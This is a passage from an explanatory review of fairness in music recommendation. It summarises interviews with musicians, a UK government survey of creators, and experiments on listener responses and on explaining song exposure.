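All the extra viewing in the model comes from people like her, since anyone who valued their favourite title above 0 would have watched something anyway. Viewers as a group can still benefit, because others switch from the superstar to a title they prefer without watching any more. She may benefit too if the bonus represents the effort a recommendation saves her, as Aridor and colleagues interpret it. But viewing hours would rise by the same amount if the bonus came from catching her attention when she was too tired to decide. To tell the difference, Netflix could ask a random sample from each group the next day whether they were glad they had watched.

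## What artists and listeners say

Interviews with artists and listeners can show which baselines artists accept and which complaints a measure of exposure would miss. They can't determine which distribution of plays is fair, because an artist can be wrong about what they deserve. Experiments can't determine this either, though they can measure how a change in a recommender redistributes plays.

### What artists agree and disagree about

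Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *What is fair?*, interviewed nine musicians who had started their careers in Spain, Uruguay or Cuba. Seven were men and two were women, and their music ranged from flamenco to dubstep. After a short introduction to recommenders, the researchers asked open questions, such as how many of every 100 recommendations should be new artists. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists’ Voices*, adapted the questions for 14 interviews with musicians in the Netherlands. Three of the interviews were with two people, so 17 people took part.

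| Should services do this? | Spanish-speaking artists (9 interviews) | Artists in the Netherlands (14 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Promote women to reach a gender balance | All in favour | 7 in favour, 5 against, 2 undecided |
| Recommend more local music | In favour, but only 3 clearly wanted quotas | 6 in favour (4 of them with quotas), 4 preferred a global approach, 4 undecided |
| Recommend less popular music | All in favour | Generally in favour |
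| Push listeners beyond their usual tastes | Generally against | All in favour |

Some musicians in both groups argued that services should recommend women about as often as men because women are half the world's population. The Last.fm algorithm gave women about a quarter of its recommendations, in line with past listening, which is only about half the share these musicians argued for.

The musicians in the Netherlands who objected mostly said that gender shouldn't affect which artists a service recommends. A recommender with no data on gender satisfies this principle in one sense, but if it learns from people who mostly play men, it will mostly recommend men. A metal musician added that listeners in her genre can't always hear whether a singer is a man or a woman, so software that inferred gender from the sound would make mistakes. Another woman was undecided and said, "Women are not some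 kind of helpless children." One musician on the other side argued that if services keep reflecting current listening, girls will find fewer artists to identify with and fewer of them will take up music. The simulations of feedback leave out this effect because they don't model who becomes a musician.

The Spanish-speaking group may have been less united on gender than the table suggests. Ferraro and colleagues sorted 752 passages from the interviews by topic, and one of the nine musicians has no passage under gender balance, though he may have mentioned it in a passage they filed under another topic. They also report that everyone raised the under-representation of women when asked an open question that didn't mention gender. But one of their published guiding questions gives gender as an example of a pattern that services could reproduce or change.

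The musicians disagreed even about what counts as "local" music. One Uruguayan wanted to define it by distance, because Brazilian influence is stronger than Uruguayan influence near the border. A musician from Cuba proposed reversing the usual quota, so that services in large markets would have to include music from small ones. Those who opposed quotas feared that listeners who don't like local music would leave.

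Several musicians in the Netherlands complained, by contrast, that Spotify's "Fans also like" section paired them with other Dutch acts that sounded nothing like them. In the European Commission's study, a recommendation tool returned almost no local songs unless the researchers put some in. These accounts can both be true because they concern different features, and small Dutch acts may share many fans. Artists can reliably report what appears on their own pages, but that is weak evidence of what listeners hear elsewhere on the service.

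Most of the musicians wanted services to give new acts some space. Four in the Spanish-speaking group suggested a minimum quota of beginners in everyone's recommendations, while others thought newcomers should find an audience by other means. That group also split over whether artists with more songs should get more recommendations, with three in favour, four against and two undecided. In effect, they disagreed about whether to use the catalogue as a baseline. One said that people will naturally come across someone who has made 25 records, while another said they knew many amazing bands with only one album.

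Both the Spanish-speaking musicians and those in the Netherlands wanted more control over how services present them. Two Spanish-speaking musicians complained that their profiles opened with their most-played songs. One of them had made those songs ten years earlier, and he also objected that an automatic "radio" station based on his band included acts he rejected ideologically. An audit would count his band's songs on that station as exposure, even though he objected to acts played alongside them. Most of the Spanish-speaking musicians wanted services to promote their latest releases if they couldn't choose the songs themselves. Some in the Netherlands preferred to start with their most popular songs, which they thought had the best chance of success.

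Neither study can show how common these views are. The samples are small, the musicians in the Netherlands volunteered, and the interviewers knew who they were talking to. Dinnissen and Bauer acknowledge that people may have given answers they thought the interviewer wanted. They also can't tell whether culture explains the differences between the groups, and the pandemic had made musicians more dependent on streaming by the time of the later interviews.

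### Nine in ten creators are worried

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The impact of recommendation algorithms on the UK's music industry* (2023) is a British government review that followed a parliamentary inquiry into streaming. The Centre surveyed 102 creators, polled about 4,000 adults, and interviewed people from record labels, streaming services and musicians' organisations. Of the creators, 89.2% said they were concerned that biased algorithms could favour certain artists or labels, 85.3% were concerned about bias between genres, and 67.7% about bias between demographic groups. The Centre wrote that feelings of mistreatment and suspicion were widespread but "not necessarily justified".

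The survey result and the Centre's remark are compatible, because the creators expressed a worry that the Centre concluded existing research could neither confirm nor dispel. There was more research on popularity than on gender, and very little on ethnicity or class. The Centre also found no evidence for the common belief that artists on major labels get better information from streaming services. However, it relied partly on conversations with major labels and the services, which have an interest in denying such an advantage.

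The 89.2% of surveyed creators who were concerned about favouritism may not all believe it is happening, because people can be concerned about something they think is possible but unlikely. The full survey results from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also show that the question's introduction described prioritisation as potentially "skewed or unfair", which could have raised the figure.

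The respondents were also atypical. The Centre recruited them through social media and musicians' organisations, and people who were already worried were probably more likely to answer. Of the 102, 75 were men and 89 were white. One was a rapper, and nobody chose grime as a genre. Only two of the 79 featured artists were signed to a major label. The survey therefore provides almost no information about how musicians from ethnic minorities view demographic bias, although they are among those with the most at stake.

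The answers about creators' own experience are more reliable because they didn't require guessing how a hidden system works. More than three-quarters disagreed that they would know whom to contact if a service's recommendations seemed to treat them unfairly. To improve their chances of being recommended, 53.5% had changed how they released music, or their representatives had, and 16.7% had changed the music itself. A third said recommendations had helped new listeners find them, while 38% disagreed.

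A musician who can't find out how a service ranks songs, but knows that Discovery Mode offers promotion in return for lower royalties, has some reason to suspect that money influences recommendations in other ways, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Reassurance from the services may not help much. Some of them told the Centre that listeners themselves choose about 70% of what they play, but Silvia Montello, the head of the Association of Independent Music, told ArtsProfessional that this figure was "questionable" and needed clarification.

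The public was less worried than the creators. In the Centre's poll, 46% were concerned about how unfair bias might affect artists and 45% were not.

### How listeners respond

Some of the artists feared that listeners would leave if services recommended more obscure music. The experiment by Ungruh and colleagues suggests that this needn't happen, at least when people are looking for something new. They gave each of 40 Spotify users three personalised lists of 25 songs. One came from an ordinary collaborative-filtering algorithm. For another, the researchers reordered the algorithm's suggestions to match the mix of popular and obscure songs in the person's profile. For the third, they reserved some places for the least popular songs, which made up 76% of the catalogue but only a fifth of the listening data. Participants then chose five songs from each list that they might add to their playlists.

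Satisfaction held up with both corrections, and the guaranteed places for obscure songs gave people a sense of discovery. But a test with 40 people could miss a modest fall in satisfaction, and the task encouraged them to explore. Someone who wants background music while cooking may care more about familiarity. The profiles were also partly inferred, because Spotify supplied only each person's top 50 songs and the researchers added others that Spotify's own recommender identified as similar.

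Telling listeners more about songs had much less effect in an experiment reported by Khan, Herder and colleagues in *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (2026). They asked 28 people living in the Netherlands to rank 20 well-known songs by personal taste. Twelve of the songs represented four categories: women artists, music associated with older generations, songs with LGBTQ+ associations, and songs in Dutch, French or German. The other eight were mainstream hits. Participants tried to sort songs into the categories and compared their answers with the researchers'. They then saw their original ranking with the categories labelled and could change it. Twenty-four participants changed nothing, and the other four made only small changes.

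Khan and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to stick with a choice they have already made, but the design allows other explanations. Leaving the ranking alone took no effort, and participants had just worked with the same categories that appeared on the labels. More importantly, a label such as "women artists" gives people little reason to change how much they like a song they already know. It doesn't show that the artist gets less exposure than equally well-liked men. Someone could want services to recommend more women and still rank the songs exactly as before. The experiment suggests that labels alone won't change what people prefer, but it can't show whether they would object to a fairer recommender.

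Many listeners may not have thought much about fairness in recommendations. For *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italian listeners recruited through a website that pays research participants. They asked one broad question, let people talk freely, then analysed which emotionally significant words occurred together. They found that the listeners often used streaming services out of routine, felt detached from the algorithms and had little critical understanding of them. The listeners noticed differences in language and national culture, but were less aware of problems with how services represent women.

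The opening question may have contributed to this difference. It was about how well algorithms reflect "musical realities", and it mentioned the Italian music scene but not gender. The method also requires a lot of interpretation, because it draws on psychoanalytic ideas about the unconscious meanings of words. Porcaro and Monaldi treat their findings as hypotheses. If the findings are right, a service that asked its users what was unfair would hear more about language than about gender, whichever problem was greater.

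### Explaining exposure to artists

Artists in both sets of interviews wanted to know why services recommended some songs and not others. A member of one of Uruguay's biggest bands couldn't tell whether the band was missing from playlists because of something it had done or because the service didn't want it there. Another musician said he would understand a shopkeeper's decision about what to display much better than an algorithm's. His complaint is about how the decision is made, so more exposure wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

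Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, have developed a way to explain exposure across a whole service. They define it as

exposure of song *i* = users with *i* in their top ten recommendations / all users.

Researchers trained three recommenders on music data from Last.fm and film data from MovieLens and calculated the exposure of every item. They then trained a simpler model to predict that exposure from a few properties, such as an item's popularity, its release year and how often people with similar tastes had played it. The simpler model accounted for 83% to 93% of the variation in exposure.

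On the music data, a single property could account for 60% to 70% of the variation. That property was the song's popularity for two of the recommenders and, for the third, how much of people's listening consisted of songs with a similar audience. Properties that an artist could change, such as a song's energy or whether it had vocals, hardly mattered. A musician given an accurate explanation might therefore find out that few people have played her song and that she can't do much about it. Varasteh and Burke argue that this is still useful, because artists would learn that low exposure doesn't necessarily mean poor quality and could stop relying on rumours.

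It is less clear whether the method would help artists on a commercial service. Unlike many live services, the three recommenders learn only from who played what, so the sound of a song was bound to have little influence on them. Several of the properties are also averages over the users who were recommended the song. If there were none, the researchers set these properties to zero, which shows only that nobody was recommended the song. Varasteh and Burke defend this because they want to describe the recommender's behaviour, not predict what would have changed it, but an artist with no exposure is likely to want that prediction.

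Varasteh and Burke haven't yet tested their explanations with artists. *Fairness and Transparency in Music Recommender Systems* (2024) sets out a broader plan to make recommendations clearer to both artists and listeners. Streaming services have a reason to resist, since some told the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that artists would use more detailed information to tailor their music to the algorithm. One musician in the Netherlands also worried that artists might start making music to please users instead of themselves. But many artists already adapt their releases without knowing what works, and some of the Centre's interviewees argued that secrecy favours artists who can afford to experiment.

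### Conflicts that a survey can't resolve

Even a large, representative survey of well-informed people wouldn't show how to reconcile conflicting interests. Suppose a band wants a service to promote its new album, while most of its listeners want the hit from ten years ago. A survey could count the people on each side but couldn't establish whether the band has any right to decide. Dinnissen and Bauer noted in their 2022 review of fairness research that optimising only for listeners' satisfaction can be unfair to artists, some listeners or both.

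Artists' interests also conflict with one another. A musician can support more recommendations for beginners, women, local acts and their own latest release when a researcher asks about each separately, but a list of ten songs may not have room for them all. Researchers could show the conflict by asking people to fill the ten places themselves. The rough numbers given in interviews also differed. One Spanish-speaking musician thought it made sense for half of all recommendations to be new artists, while one in the Netherlands suggested keeping 80% close to what the listener already played.

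Many of the artists would let listeners decide, with a button for new music or sliders for how famous or local the recommended artists should be. This would reduce the conflict for people who use the controls. Everyone else would get the default, and the service would still have to choose how many newcomers to include in it.
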